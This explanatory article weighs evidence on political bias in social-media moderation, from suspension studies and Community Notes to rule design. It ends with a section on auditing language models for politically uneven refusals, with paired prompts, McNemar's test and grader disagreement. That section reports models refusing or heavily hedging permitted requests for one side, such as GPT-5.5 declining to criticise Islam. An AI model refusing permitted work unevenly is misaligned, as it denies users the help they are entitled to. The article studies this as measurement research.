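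Mosleh and his colleagues can reply that their argument requires only that conservatives did more of something Twitter had a neutral reason to punish, even if sharing links didn't cause the suspensions. They found the same association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, including the Facebook activity of survey respondents in 2016 and the Twitter activity of another group in 2018. In a survey experiment in 16 countries, which tested individual claims instead of sites, conservatives were more willing to share clearly false claims about COVID-19.

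The pattern is therefore broader than one American election, though its size may change over time. Trump supporters had an obvious motive to share false claims about a stolen election in 2020. Reason suggests that after the 2016 election, Democrats were probably more likely to share dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat. According to the *Nature* study, people who share political content online do not represent the general public.

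Chowdhury, Saha and colleagues (2021) looked at rule-breaking more directly in *Examining Factors Associated with Twitter Account Suspension*. They collected 240 million election tweets by about 21 million users between late September and early December 2020, and began checking for suspended accounts on 1 January 2021. They compared the 355,573 suspended accounts they found with a similar number that were still active.

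| Average per user | Suspended | Still active |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 0.78% | 0.43% |
| Offensive tweets | 6.45% | 5.21% |
| Tweets with conspiracy hashtags or links to propaganda sites | 0.40% | 0.30% |
| Spam tweets | 0.56% | 0.38% |
| Right-leaning tweets | 7.25% | 6.00% |
| Left-leaning tweets | 3.97% | 5.65% |
| Age of account | 964 days | 1,973 days |

Suspended users broke every rule more often by these measures, but the differences were small. Cohen's d was 0.05 or less for each of the four kinds of violation, compared with 0.74 for account age. Spammers often use new accounts, so many suspensions may have had more to do with spam or fake accounts than with political speech.

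Chowdhury and colleagues write that right-leaning tweets were 100% more common among suspended users than among active users, but the percentages in their table imply 21%. The two groups differ more when right-leaning tweets are compared with left-leaning ones, which they outnumbered by 1.8 to 1 among suspended users and by less than 1.1 to 1 among active users.

This gap looks much smaller than the one in the *Nature* study, possibly because Chowdhury and colleagues started checking accounts before the Capitol attack. They also sampled everyone who discussed the election instead of people who used a candidate's hashtag, and measured tweets instead of users, which may also explain the difference. Their study can't settle whether Twitter was even-handed, because they didn't compare left-leaning and right-leaning users with similar violations. They suggest this comparison for future research.

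### How does Community Notes decide?

A stronger test would judge individual posts instead of websites, without relying on the platform or professional fact-checkers to decide what is misleading. Community Notes, a program on Twitter (now X), comes close to providing such a test. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. If a note gets enough support, X shows it under the post.

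Under simple majority rule, whichever side had more raters could decide the outcome. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), X therefore replaced majority rule with a *bridging algorithm*, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. The algorithm doesn't ask for anyone's party. It uses past ratings to place raters and notes on a scale, so that raters who tend to agree end up near each other. In simplified form, it fits the equation

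predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The last term captures ratings that depend on which side the rater is on. The note's helpfulness is the support that remains after the algorithm accounts for the other terms, and it is the main factor in whether X shows the note.

Suppose 90 raters are on the left at −1 and 10 are on the right at +1, and that they are equally generous.

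| | Left raters in favour | Right raters in favour | All raters in favour | Support halfway between the sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 81 of 90 (90%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 88% | 80% |
| Note Q | 90 of 90 (100%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 92% | 60% |

Majority voting favours note Q, while bridging favours note P. The large number of left-wing raters makes no difference to the last column.

However, this works only if zero on the scale lies halfway between the two sides. If zero were at the average rater's position, a tenth of the way from left to right, note Q's support there would be 92%, the same as in a majority vote. X's algorithm estimates the scale from the ratings, so the formula alone does not guarantee symmetric treatment of the two parties.

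The notes X shows seem accurate. MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation* reports that in a study of COVID-19 vaccine information, Community Notes matched expert opinion about 97.5% of the time.

### Whose posts get the notes?

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied 218,382 English-language notes that volunteers proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. The notes covered 162,228 posts by 39,140 users. They treated a post as misleading if a note on it reached helpful status.

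| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | about 131,100 (60%) | about 87,200 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Share of notes that reached helpful status | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| **Notes that reached helpful status** | **13,658** | **5,911** | **2.3** |

Republicans' posts drew 1.5 times as many notes, and raters upheld those notes 1.5 times as often. Together, these give the headline ratio of 2.3. Renault and colleagues describe it as a ratio of posts, but the counts add up to the number of helpful notes, so a post with two helpful notes may count twice.

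Prominent politicians don't explain the difference in how often notes reached helpful status. Volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts and only 13 reached that status, but leaving him out would raise the rate for Democrats only from 6.78% to 6.84%. After the researchers adjusted for the topic and for the author's followers, verified status and number of posts, notes on Republicans' posts still had 63% higher odds of reaching helpful status than notes on Democrats' posts.

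The gap also extends beyond politics. Republicans wrote 73.3% of the flagged posts about politics, 81.9% of those about health, and 66.9% of those on topics other than politics, science, health and the economy. *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) gives an example of a note on an unpolitical subject, which corrects a false claim that the video game *GTA 6* would appear the following week. It is hard to explain a two-to-one gap on these other topics by raters defending their party, unless many of the posts were partly political.

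Republicans could also have received more notes because they wrote more posts. To check this, Renault and colleagues sampled 474,394 English posts containing the word "the" from 2014 to 2024. Democrats wrote more of them than Republicans did, although the Republican share rose considerably after Elon Musk bought the platform. If Democrats wrote 55% of all posts, for example, a Republican's post would be 2.8 times as likely as a Democrat's to get a helpful note.

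This check gives a post seen by ten people the same weight as one seen by ten million. Volunteers can write notes only about posts they come across. In Jackson's article, the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden cite research suggesting that the platform amplified right-wing content. Republicans' posts would attract more notes if more volunteers saw them, even if the posts were no more misleading. The adjustment for followers corrects for only part of any difference in reach, and only in the comparison of success rates.

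### Could the researchers have misjudged users' politics?

X does not record its users' parties, so Renault and colleagues had to infer them. Two of their methods used the accounts a person follows, and one of these, from *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (Mosleh and Rand, 2022), looked at the politicians and other public figures among them. When the two methods disagreed or one gave no answer, the researchers used a language model to infer the person's party from up to 500 of their recent posts. They kept only people on whom at least two methods agreed.

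Random mistakes in identifying party would make the gap look smaller. If Republicans really wrote 70% of flagged posts but the methods assigned 10% of each party's posts to the wrong party, the Republican share would appear to be 66%, and the ratio between the parties would fall from 2.3 to 1.9.

Mistakes related to misinformation could exaggerate the gap instead. For example, a language model might label a conspiracy theorist a Republican because of the conspiracy theories. But the gap does not depend on the language model, since the two other methods, each used alone, gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

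Both methods can misclassify people. The method that gave the 2.1 figure scores people from −2.5 (strongly liberal) to 2.5 (strongly conservative), but the researchers counted only people above 1 as Republicans, so they counted anyone mildly conservative as a Democrat. Hashtags, which the *Nature* study used, can also mislead, because people sometimes use the other side's hashtag to argue with that side.

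### Do volunteers look harder for Republicans' mistakes?

Volunteers tend to write notes on posts by people from the other party. If more of the volunteers are Democrats, they will examine Republicans' posts more closely and find more errors there.

Renault and colleagues reply that such bias should produce many weak notes on Republicans' posts, which the bridging algorithm would then reject. But Republicans' posts received 60% of proposed notes and 70% of those rated helpful. This is good evidence that volunteers weren't simply nitpicking Republicans' posts, because nitpicking would normally have lowered the success rate of notes on those posts.

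Republicans' posts drew more notes than Democrats' posts, and those notes were more often rated helpful. This does not prove that volunteers held both parties to the same standard. The robust outcome test here treats proposing a note as the enforcement action and helpful status as showing that the action was justified. The larger number of notes suggests bias against Republicans, but their higher success rate suggests bias against Democrats, so the test is inconclusive. Volunteers might have challenged Republicans' borderline posts too readily, while Republicans posted so many blatant falsehoods that the success rate of notes on their posts stayed higher anyway.

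The success rate is also a poor measure of how many notes were justified. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that most notes stay in the "Needs More Ratings" queue. Some attract too few raters, and the algorithm holds others back because early ratings split along ideological lines. Counting these as failures can make notes on obscure or divisive posts look worse than they are.

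The quality of the writing also affects whether a note is rated helpful. R Street Institute (2026) found that 18.0% of AI-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human-written ones. That gap is larger than the gap between the parties, so the party gap could partly reflect who wrote the notes. If Democratic volunteers wrote better notes on average, notes on Republicans' posts would reach helpful status more often even if both parties' posts were equally misleading.

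Since July 2024, X has also let ordinary users request notes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that these users disproportionately request them on Democrats' posts, while the volunteers who write notes more often choose Republicans' posts. The two groups may have different politics or different ideas of what needs correcting.

In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the requests for a partial replication. They examined 98,685 English-language posts for which at least five users had requested a note, and 53.6% had received one. The volunteers seem to have chosen posts mostly on their own rather than in response to requests. Half of the posts with notes got their first within about eight hours, while a typical post took more than 13 hours to collect the five requests needed to alert the top writers. They estimate that requests prompted notes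 on only about 12% of the posts.

Chuai and colleagues then compared posts that were similar in topic, tone, type of author and how misleading they were, as estimated by the language model GPT-4.1. Posts by strongly right-leaning authors had 11.4% higher odds of receiving a note than posts by strongly left-leaning ones. This is much smaller than the 1.5-to-1 gap in proposed notes that Renault and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Chuai and colleagues looked only at posts that several people had already singled out, and many of those people were suspicious of Democrats.

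One of the controls scored authors by how often the public figures they followed had made false statements, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Conservatives tend to score higher on this measure, so controlling for it may also have removed part of any real difference in how much misinformation they share, or part of any bias in PolitiFact's ratings. The language model's estimates were imperfect too, agreeing with student raters on 80% of 200 test posts.

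With similar controls, the author's politics had no clear effect on how helpful raters found a note. Chuai and colleagues conclude that volunteers' partisan choices, real differences in misinformation, or both could explain the remaining difference in who receives notes.

### Could the raters' own politics explain the gap?

Renault and colleagues say the volunteers' political makeup cannot account for their result, because a note needs support from people who usually disagree. That holds if the bridging algorithm fully corrects for unequal numbers of raters on each side. If the zero point on its scale were too close to the views of a Democratic majority, notes on Republicans' posts could make up a larger share of helpful notes than of proposed notes, as the researchers observed.

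It is uncertain whether the volunteers are mostly Democrats. *Who Checks the Checkers?* (2024) and Chuai and colleagues both found that the sources volunteers cite lean somewhat left. But those sources were also generally factual, and a conservative volunteer may cite a left-leaning newspaper because it has the relevant fact.

Przemyslaw Grabowicz of University College Dublin raises the opposite possibility in Jackson's article. In his research, right-wing users took part in X's political polls much more than left-wing users did. He argues that Community Notes could be biased towards the right if the same is true there, though he had not tested this.

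Researchers could test the algorithm more directly because X publishes its code and the ratings. Chuai and colleagues reproduced 99.7% of X's decisions about notes with their own copy. Researchers could rerun such a copy after randomly removing ratings from the side of the scale with more, until both sides had equal numbers. If the ratio between the parties barely changed, the raters' unequal numbers would be an unlikely explanation for it.

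### Which false posts get no note?

Bridging can correct for bias among raters only when somebody writes a note. *Community Notes* (2025), which compares the program across languages, points out that the algorithm does not address bias by omission. A false post that no volunteer checks looks the same in the data as a true one.

Raters can also block a correct note. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false claim that a candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. One post that treated the supposed result as proof of fraud got 4.6 million views. People and AI systems submitted more than 50 notes correcting the claim, but none won support from both sides, even though the notes had plenty of ratings.

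Because the panel needs both sides to agree, the party that more often defends its own false claims will look more accurate than it is. The true gap would be larger than 2.3 to 1 if Republicans did this more, and smaller if Democrats did.

### What researchers told the public during the FTC inquiry

In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission conducted an inquiry into platform censorship. *FTC Comments Accuse Big Tech of Widespread Censorship* (Stepman, 2025) highlights comments from users who said that platforms had moderated their conservative views. *A Comment on the Comment Call* (DiResta) criticizes the inquiry for assuming from the start that unfair censorship had taken place. The users' complaints may well include real mistakes, but like the Media Research Center's database, they cannot show how often platforms made such mistakes with users from each party.

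In March 2025, Jackson published fourteen replies from researchers to Tech Policy Press, which had asked them whether platforms moderate one side more and why. In his summary, he wrote that conservatives face more moderation because they are more likely to share untrustworthy news. Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson of New York University agreed that, according to most research, the likely cause is a difference in how much misinformation each side shares, but said this may not settle the question for many observers. If fact-checkers define misinformation in a biased way, moderation that follows their definition can look unbiased, so Tucker and Sanderson thought evidence from Community Notes might be more convincing.

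David Rand, a co-author of both the *Nature* and Community Notes studies, told Jackson that 67% more Republican than Democratic posts had been flagged. The published paper reports 2.3 times as many. Rand's earlier figure is close to the ratio of 1.7 obtained by using only one of the methods for inferring partisanship. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size.

Broniatowski's reply concerned vaccine misinformation on Facebook, whose policies led it to remove vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones. He called this flawed enforcement, not political bias, partly because Facebook also seems to have removed some pro-vaccine content. But errors against both sides do not rule out bias, since they may affect one side more often. Broniatowski acknowledged that his team had not examined whether platforms departed from their published policies.

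Twitter's enforcement was also ineffective in some cases. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) found that several groups of vaccine-sceptical accounts produced a growing share of tweets about vaccines despite the platform's attempts to stop them. A platform can sanction one side more often and still fail to act on most of that side's violations.

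In 2019, Filippo Menczer of Indiana University and his team ran automated accounts on Twitter for five months. To remove differences in users' behaviour, the accounts all acted in the same neutral way, but they started by following news sources with different politics. The accounts that started on the right saw more low-credibility content and gained more followers, and the team found no evidence that platform bias caused these differences. The experiment mainly tested what accounts see, so it provides little evidence about whether Twitter suspended people fairly. Menczer warned that his studies cannot rule out censorship today, and mentioned reports that X had suspended several liberal journalists under Musk.

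Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute accepted that conservatives' use of low-rated sources may explain much of the gap. But he also cited a 2023 survey in which 90% of misinformation experts leaned left, and said their views may have influenced early moderation. The survey helps explain why some people who are not persuaded by expert ratings accept ratings by Republicans and by politically mixed groups, but it does not show that the experts judged posts unfairly.

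In July 2026, the FTC's chairman proposed treating some AI outputs as potentially deceptive under consumer protection law, and opponents called the plan unconstitutional regulation of speech, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026).

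## Can a rule be biased even if it is applied evenly?

Fact-checkers, balanced panels and Community Notes can help determine whether a post is misleading, but not whether a platform should have a rule against misleading posts or how broad that rule should be. Violation rates are always measured against a particular rule, so an audit can show that enforcement is unbiased without showing that the rule itself is.

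Bakalar and colleagues at Facebook consider fairness at three levels. The *product* level concerns a product's goals and how it balances different people's interests, such as whether Facebook should judge the truth of posts at all. The *policy* level concerns the rules that put the company's values into practice, such as which falsehoods Facebook should remove. The *implementation* level concerns whether labellers and models follow those rules equally well for everyone, so it covers whether Facebook removes those falsehoods evenly.

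If tests of a system's implementation show no disparity but people still consider the system unfair, Bakalar and colleagues recommend examining the product and its policies more closely.

### Moving the boundary

Suppose groups A and B each publish 10,000 posts during an epidemic. Everyone agrees on which claims are false, and the enforcer makes no mistakes. A posts 100 fake cures, 300 false stories about the origin of the disease and 50 exaggerations of how deadly it is. B posts 150 fake cures, 50 false origin stories and 300 exaggerations.

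| What the rule bans | A's violation rate | B's violation rate | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake cures | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.67 |
| Fake cures and origin stories | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| Fake cures and exaggerations | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.33 |
| All three | 4.5% | 5.0% | 0.9 |

Under every version of the rule, the enforcer has perfect precision and detection for both groups. The posts don't change from row to row, but whoever writes the rule determines which group breaks it more often.

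Definitions of misinformation vary widely in practice too. The Pulitzer Center cites a 2020 paper that found clearly fabricated news made up only 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. A definition that included every false statement would cover far more.

### Who decides what counts as misinformation?

Some critics say that people of one political leaning define what counts as misinformation. The R Street Institute's *It's Time to Define Misinformation and Disinformation* calls for more right-of-centre scholars in the field, citing a survey that appears to be *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay, Berriche and colleagues, 2023), which covered 150 academics. Its *Demographics appendix* (2023) lists 126 as left of centre, 15 as centrist, 7 as slightly right of centre and none further right. Only 43 of the academics were from the United States, and they do not write platforms'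 rules.

Most of the experts agreed that pseudoscience (85%) and conspiracy theories (79%) are misinformation and that satire is not. They disagreed about less clear cases, such as hyperpartisan headlines, which 64% of psychologists but only 23% of political scientists counted as misinformation. So this mostly left-leaning field did not share a single definition. But when experts disagree like this, politics can influence what a platform counts as misinformation, and Altay and colleagues warn that governments can use vague definitions to silence opponents.

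Other critics object to platforms policing falsehood at all, whoever defines it. Before the pandemic, platform executives similarly insisted that their companies should not be "arbiters of truth", as Douek (2025) recounts in *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation*.

Defenders reply that a rule with a legitimate purpose, such as preventing harm from falsehoods, may affect groups unequally because the groups behave differently. They can answer the charge that definitions are one-sided by citing the ratings by Republicans alone in the *Nature* study by Mosleh and his co-authors, and the Community Notes data of Renault and colleagues, which rely on cross-party agreement. Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls misinformation a "vague, subjective, and highly contested category" but accepts that the Republicans' ratings complicate Republican politicians'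 account.

This evidence is a much stronger response to the complaint about who defines the category than to the complaint about policing falsehood, because a Republican may distrust a website and still think that Twitter should take no action against links to it.

### How health rules became political

Medical misinformation once looked like an easy case for a rule against falsehood. According to Douek, platforms that had generally refused to remove posts just for being false began to remove some claims about COVID-19 in early 2020. They said they made this exception because these falsehoods could lead directly to physical harm and because authorities such as the World Health Organization (WHO) could say what was true.

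The second reason soon became harder to defend. The WHO and the US Surgeon General at first told the public that masks were unnecessary, and some platforms banned advertisements for them. A few months later, mask mandates were widespread and the platforms had to reverse the bans.

The first reason weakened as platforms, under pressure to do more, extended their rules to claims less closely tied to physical harm. Some removed posts saying that 5G phone networks spread the virus or that people had manufactured it. Douek contrasts someone who swallows a harmful "cure" without understanding the danger with someone who knowingly destroys property by setting fire to a phone mast because of a 5G rumour.

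Facebook banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made for about four months and lifted the ban in May 2021. A moderator who followed its rules perfectly would have removed such a post in April and left up an identical one in June. The violation rate among people who made the claim would have fallen even if they kept posting the same thing. Twitter and YouTube permitted the theory that the virus came from a laboratory, but critics often treated Facebook's ban as typical of platforms in general.

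Twitter dropped its COVID-19 misinformation policy in 2022. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, which owns Facebook, wrote that the company had made some choices during the pandemic that it would not make today.

Douek objects to the rules, but she does not think this history shows a bias against conservatives. She calls that charge "repeatedly debunked", a stronger claim than the *Nature* study she cites can support. She argues that falsity alone should not justify suppressing speech in public debate, and that platforms need a clear link to a specific harm before they suppress it. She takes this principle from First Amendment law, which does not bind platforms. She also argues that when platforms overreach, users stop trusting them, which makes later moderation less effective. She acknowledges that these concerns could seem abstract in 2020, when people feared that false claims were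 causing many deaths.

### Would a less unequal rule do the same job?

A third view accepts that platforms may restrict falsehoods but asks whether another rule would achieve the same purpose with less unequal effects. American employment law asks a similar question. In the case about Duke Power's diploma requirement, the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* held that the law forbids practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show a business necessity. Lawyers call such an effect *disparate impact*. The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) sets out the steps of a claim:

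1. The worker shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves its legitimate needs.

This law covers employment and does not protect political opinion. The First Amendment also gives platforms wide freedom to choose their rules. But people can still use the same reasoning to judge whether a platform's rule is fair.

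Suppose the platform in the invented epidemic bans fake cures and origin stories to prevent physical harm. If one fake cure in 20 injures somebody, removing all 250 prevents about 12.5 injuries. If one origin story in 1,000 does, removing all 350 prevents about 0.35 more. Banning origin stories too therefore prevents less than 3% more injuries, but it removes another 300 of A's posts and only 50 of B's. A ban on fake cures alone would prevent nearly as many injuries and affect the groups less unequally. If origin stories were as dangerous as fake cures, the narrower ban would not be an adequate substitute, and the platform could defend the wider one despite its effect on A.

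Opponents of the disparate impact standard say it condemns fair rules based on numbers alone. The U.S. Department of Education announced in 2026 that it was removing the standard from its civil rights regulations. It says previous administrations found schools guilty for "even-handedly applying race-neutral policies", and that the standard effectively required schools to practice racial balancing. The Justice Department had already dropped the standard from its regulations, arguing in the Federal Register (2025) that the underlying statute prohibits intentional discrimination. In June 2026, it concluded that federal guidelines on disparate impact had pressured employers to discriminate by race, according to Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*. The employment statute has not changed, and the law firm Ogletree notes that private plaintiffs and state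 agencies can still enforce it.

Platforms could use balancing too. In the invented case, a platform that bans fake cures and origin stories could bring the groups' violation rates closer by also banning exaggerations. If exaggerations harmed nobody, this would remove 300 of B's posts only to make the statistics look better. The second and third steps of the legal test give some protection against this, because a rule with an unequal effect still passes if it serves its purpose better than the alternatives.

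People make the same arguments about moderation, though not always from the same political side. Those who treat the Media Research Center's 54-to-1 ratio as proof of bias are inferring discrimination from unequal results, which the Education Department says officials should not do. The reply that the platforms' rules were neutral is the kind of defence the department accepts.

### Can a neutral rule discourage a minority from posting?

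In the epidemic example, the rule affects the groups unequally because they post different falsehoods. *Spiral of Silence*, a theoretical paper by Bao and Liu, describes how a rule against toxic posts could disadvantage a political minority even if both groups had equally many toxic users. The model makes four main assumptions:

- Each user belongs to a political majority or minority and is permanently either toxic or civil.
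- Readers dislike toxic posts and posts from the other side. A number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight they give to politics rather than toxicity.
- The platform removes the same share of toxic posts from both groups. When fewer posts remain, each reaches more readers.
- Likes encourage people to post and dislikes discourage them, although people also have their own reasons for posting.

Removing toxic posts therefore gives civil posts a larger audience. Whether their authors benefit depends on who is in that audience. If a dislike discourages an author as much as a like encourages one, the paper's equations for civil posts simplify to

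average reaction per reader = 1/4 − α × share of readers from the other side

Suppose the majority makes up 70% of users, the minority makes up 30%, and α is 0.5. The average reaction is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.3, or +0.10, for a majority author and 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.7, or −0.10, for a minority author. A larger audience encourages the majority author to post more and the minority author to post less.

Bao and Liu prove that stricter moderation can affect civil users in three ways. With groups of these sizes, civil users in both groups post more if α is below about 0.36 and less if it is above about 0.83. Between those values, those in the majority post more and those in the minority post less. This result does not depend on which group has more toxic users. When the groups have equally many toxic users, stricter moderation also widens the gap between how much majority and minority readers enjoy the platform,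 although everyone sees less toxicity.

Two remedies are only partly effective. Showing posts mainly to people on the author's own side protects minority authors from hostility, but it shrinks their audience and, if moderation is weak, lets more toxic posts from the minority survive. Politically neutral users can also reduce hostility, but only if there are enough of them. If there are few, stricter moderation may lead them to post less. The main results still hold if toxic users enjoy attacks on the other side or like provoking angry reactions.

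The paper does not test any of this on data. It predicts that after moderation becomes stricter, minority authors will post less and receive more negative reactions than majority authors of similar content, but leaves this for other researchers to test. The model omits advertisers and people who leave the platform. It also assumes that toxic users never become more polite to avoid removal, although encouraging them to do so is one purpose of a toxicity rule.

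Bao and Liu suggest that their model offers another explanation for why one side loses more content, but the platform in the model never removes a civil post. The minority loses civil posts because its members choose not to write them, so a count of removals would not include them. The missing posts could still affect an audit by raising the minority's violation rate. If a minority writes 950 civil posts and 50 toxic ones, its violation rate is 5%. If its members stop writing 200 of the civil posts, the rate rises to 6.25%, even though nobody has become more toxic.

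### Which parts of the dispute can data decide?

Agreement about what is false would probably not end the political dispute. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans headlines and told them that fact-checkers had found these false. Each person saw one headline that favoured their own party and one that favoured the other. Democrats said the platform should remove a headline 69% of the time, and Republicans 34%. Republicans considered removal censorship 65% of the time, and Democrats 29%.

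Some respondents did not believe the fact-checkers, and about a fifth of the headlines were rated as accurate. Even among those who agreed that a headline was false, Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed.

Party loyalty explained less of the gap than disagreement over whether platforms should remove falsehoods at all. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that favoured Republicans and 64% of those that favoured their own party. Republicans wanted to remove about a third of each kind. This disagreement may not be permanent, since Appel and colleagues cite a study from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats supported free speech more strongly than Republicans did.

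Evidence about harm might change more minds. Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, asked 2,564 people about posts that denied, for example, the Holocaust or climate change. Most preferred to remove harmful misinformation, and respondents were more likely to remove it when its consequences were severe. The poster's political leaning made little or no difference, although Republican and Democratic respondents disagreed about removal.

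Platforms could collect much of the relevant evidence. They could label one random sample of posts under several versions of a rule and publish each group's violation rate for every version. They could also estimate how much harm different kinds of claim cause, and test whether a narrower ban or a warning label prevents nearly as much harm as a broader ban. A platform could test Bao and Liu's prediction by introducing a stricter toxicity rule in some randomly chosen communities before others and measuring whether civil members of the political minority post less.

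People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about how much harm justifies removing a false claim, or how much effectiveness a platform should give up to make a rule's effects less unequal, because these are value judgments.

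## What do paired prompts show about political bias in model refusals?

A language model may refuse one political side's supporters more often simply because they make more requests that it should refuse, just as a moderator may remove more posts from the side that breaks more rules.

Someone auditing a language model has an advantage over someone auditing a social platform, because the model's auditor can write the requests. Anyone with access to the model can send it thousands of requests and read every answer, including those to requests it did not refuse. Shukla and colleagues did something similar when they sent their own comments through Twitch's filter, but platforms rarely allow this.

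Refusals are also harder to count than removals, because a post usually stays up or comes down, while a model can do only part of a task or add so many caveats that the result is of little use.

### What does a pair hold fixed?

An auditor might ask a model for a persuasive essay supporting stricter gun laws and, in a separate conversation, for one supporting looser gun laws. If the two requests are equivalent, either both break the model's rules or neither does. Both sides then have the same violation rate by design, whatever real users ask for, so the auditor needs no controls to compare them. If the model refuses one side more often, and the gap is too large to be chance, its detection rate or false positive rate must differ between the two sides.

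The auditor still needs to know the rule to say which answer was the mistake. The model was wrong to refuse one essay if both are harmless, but wrong to write the other if both break a rule against writing political propaganda.

Two prompts that differ only in the group they name can still suggest different circumstances to a model. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, asked models to explain situations that differed only in a group label, such as a Black or a white employee whom colleagues keep interrupting. Han then replaced the labels with descriptions of each person's position at work, and in other versions supplied evidence about that position. In 12 of 32 sets of prompts, the difference that GPT-5.1 had shown between the labels became less stable. The model may have been reacting partly to circumstances that the label suggested. Political labels could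 also suggest different circumstances, and some political requests have no fair equivalent for the other side.

### How does McNemar's test work?

Suppose an auditor sends a model 400 pairs, each with a request that serves side X and a counterpart that serves side Y.

| | Refused Y | Answered Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused X** | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| **Answered X** | 6 | 368 | 374 |
| **Total** | 14 | 386 | 400 |

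The refusal rates are 6.5% for X and 3.5% for Y. *McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain the gap:

1. Set aside the 376 pairs in which the model treated both requests alike. They say nothing about which side it favours.
2. In the other 24 pairs, the model refused only one request. If it were even-handed, each of these refusals would be equally likely to fall on X or Y, so about 12 should fall on each.
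3. Square the difference between the two counts and divide by their sum: (18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 144 / 24 = 6.0.
4. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. An even-handed model would produce a value of 6.0 or more about 1.4% of the time, so p is about 0.014.

The chi-squared distribution is an approximation, which is less reliable for a sample as small as 24 refusals. An exact test that treats each refusal as a fair coin toss gives p = 0.023, which leads to the same conclusion.

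Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes variation between topics, some of which lead to refusals whichever side the request serves. If the auditor had treated the 400 X requests and the 400 Y requests as unrelated samples, p would have been about 0.05.

A small bias can produce a small p-value. The gap here is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 5.4. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but auditors often put one topic into several templates. If 12 of the 18 refusals of X concerned abortion, the result would mostly reflect how the model handles that topic. And an auditor who ran 154 tests, covering 11 models on 14 topics, could expect up to about eight p-values below 0.05 even if every model were even-handed.

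The total refusal rate shows none of this. The model in the example refused 40 of 800 requests, or 5%, and the total would be the same if it had refused 20 requests from each side, or 14 from X and 26 from Y.

### What counts as a refusal?

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was asked to criticize two religions. For Christianity, it gave a long list of harms. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack", but then criticized blasphemy laws, theocratic government and extremist movements. Phan and colleagues label the second answer a flat refusal, though another grader could reasonably call it a partial refusal or a heavily hedged answer.

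*Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes a test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that separates these possibilities. A language model grades each answer on a scale from literal compliance to unhelpful non-compliance. Caveats and apologies don't count as refusal if the tested model does the task. A separate scale from 1 to 5 measures hedging, from a confident argument to one so qualified that the reader can hardly find a position in it. The grader also judges whether one of the two answers is better or both are similarly helpful.

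Counting partial refusals as refusals can change the totals a great deal. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) found that the Chinese model Qwen3.5-122B fully refused 22.2% of requests about conflicts between countries and partly refused another 21.2%. An auditor should therefore decide whether partial refusals count before seeing which side that choice favours, or report the results both ways.

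Graders also disagree. In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), three models graded 2,419 pairs of answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, compared with 97.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Cohere's Command-A tended to give high refusal scores where the other two gave low ones, apparently because it applied the scale backwards. It also rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two graders did.

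High agreement between graders can partly reflect chance. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs about whether the model had been even-handed. Most pairs were even-handed, so the graders would often have agreed by chance, and their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.55. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude gave more weight than GPT-5 to whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation.

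### What have the laboratories published?

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for six models on 1,350 pairs, which covered 150 topics in American politics and nine kinds of task, such as essays, stories and jokes. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged these shares of the pairs even-handed:

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
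| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

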